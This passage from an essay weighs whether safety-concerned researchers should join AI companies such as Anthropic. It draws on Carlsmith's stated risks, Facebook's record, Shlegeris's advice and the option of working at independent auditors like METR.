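- Working there could stop him from speaking freely. He agreed in advance that he needs approval only for writing about his own work at the company, and would treat it as a strong reason to leave if the arrangement failed.
- The company could change his views. He plans to keep in touch with people who disagree with it and to stay financially able to leave, but admits that some risk remains.
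- His joining could make people trust Anthropic too much. He used the essay to list his disagreements with the company, including that he worries more about misalignment than most of its staff seem to.

Facebook's record is weak evidence against Carlsmith's choice to work on a model's character, because companies rarely refuse work that also improves the product. It is stronger evidence against joining a lab to persuade it to delay or cancel a model, because Facebook's staff failed at something similar when a measure would have hurt the business.

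The choice of company also matters. Shlegeris argued that ten worried people inside a careless company are much better than none, and he usually advises safety staff against leaving a company that has very few of them. He made an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would already try to adopt reasonable safeguards that one more makes less difference. His reasoning favours joining the labs that care least about safety, where the work is probably also the most unpleasant. In his experience, most people who left such companies did so because they disliked working there and expected to do better research elsewhere.

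At Anthropic, at least, employees can sometimes voice concerns publicly without leaving. Nolan reported that important employees who still worked there publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. Benton, who had worked under one of them, said his former colleagues feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and that they might take part in enormous harm if they carried on.

Benton chose something in between by going to METR, some of whose staff now work in Anthropic's offices. Other former lab employees have founded independent auditing organisations such as AVERI. An auditor can publish a finding that an employee could not, but cannot build the missing safeguard and relies on the company for access.

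Unlike readers of the Facebook documents, employees who are deciding whether to stay can count their own proposals, including the ones their managers accepted and the ones they never dared to make.
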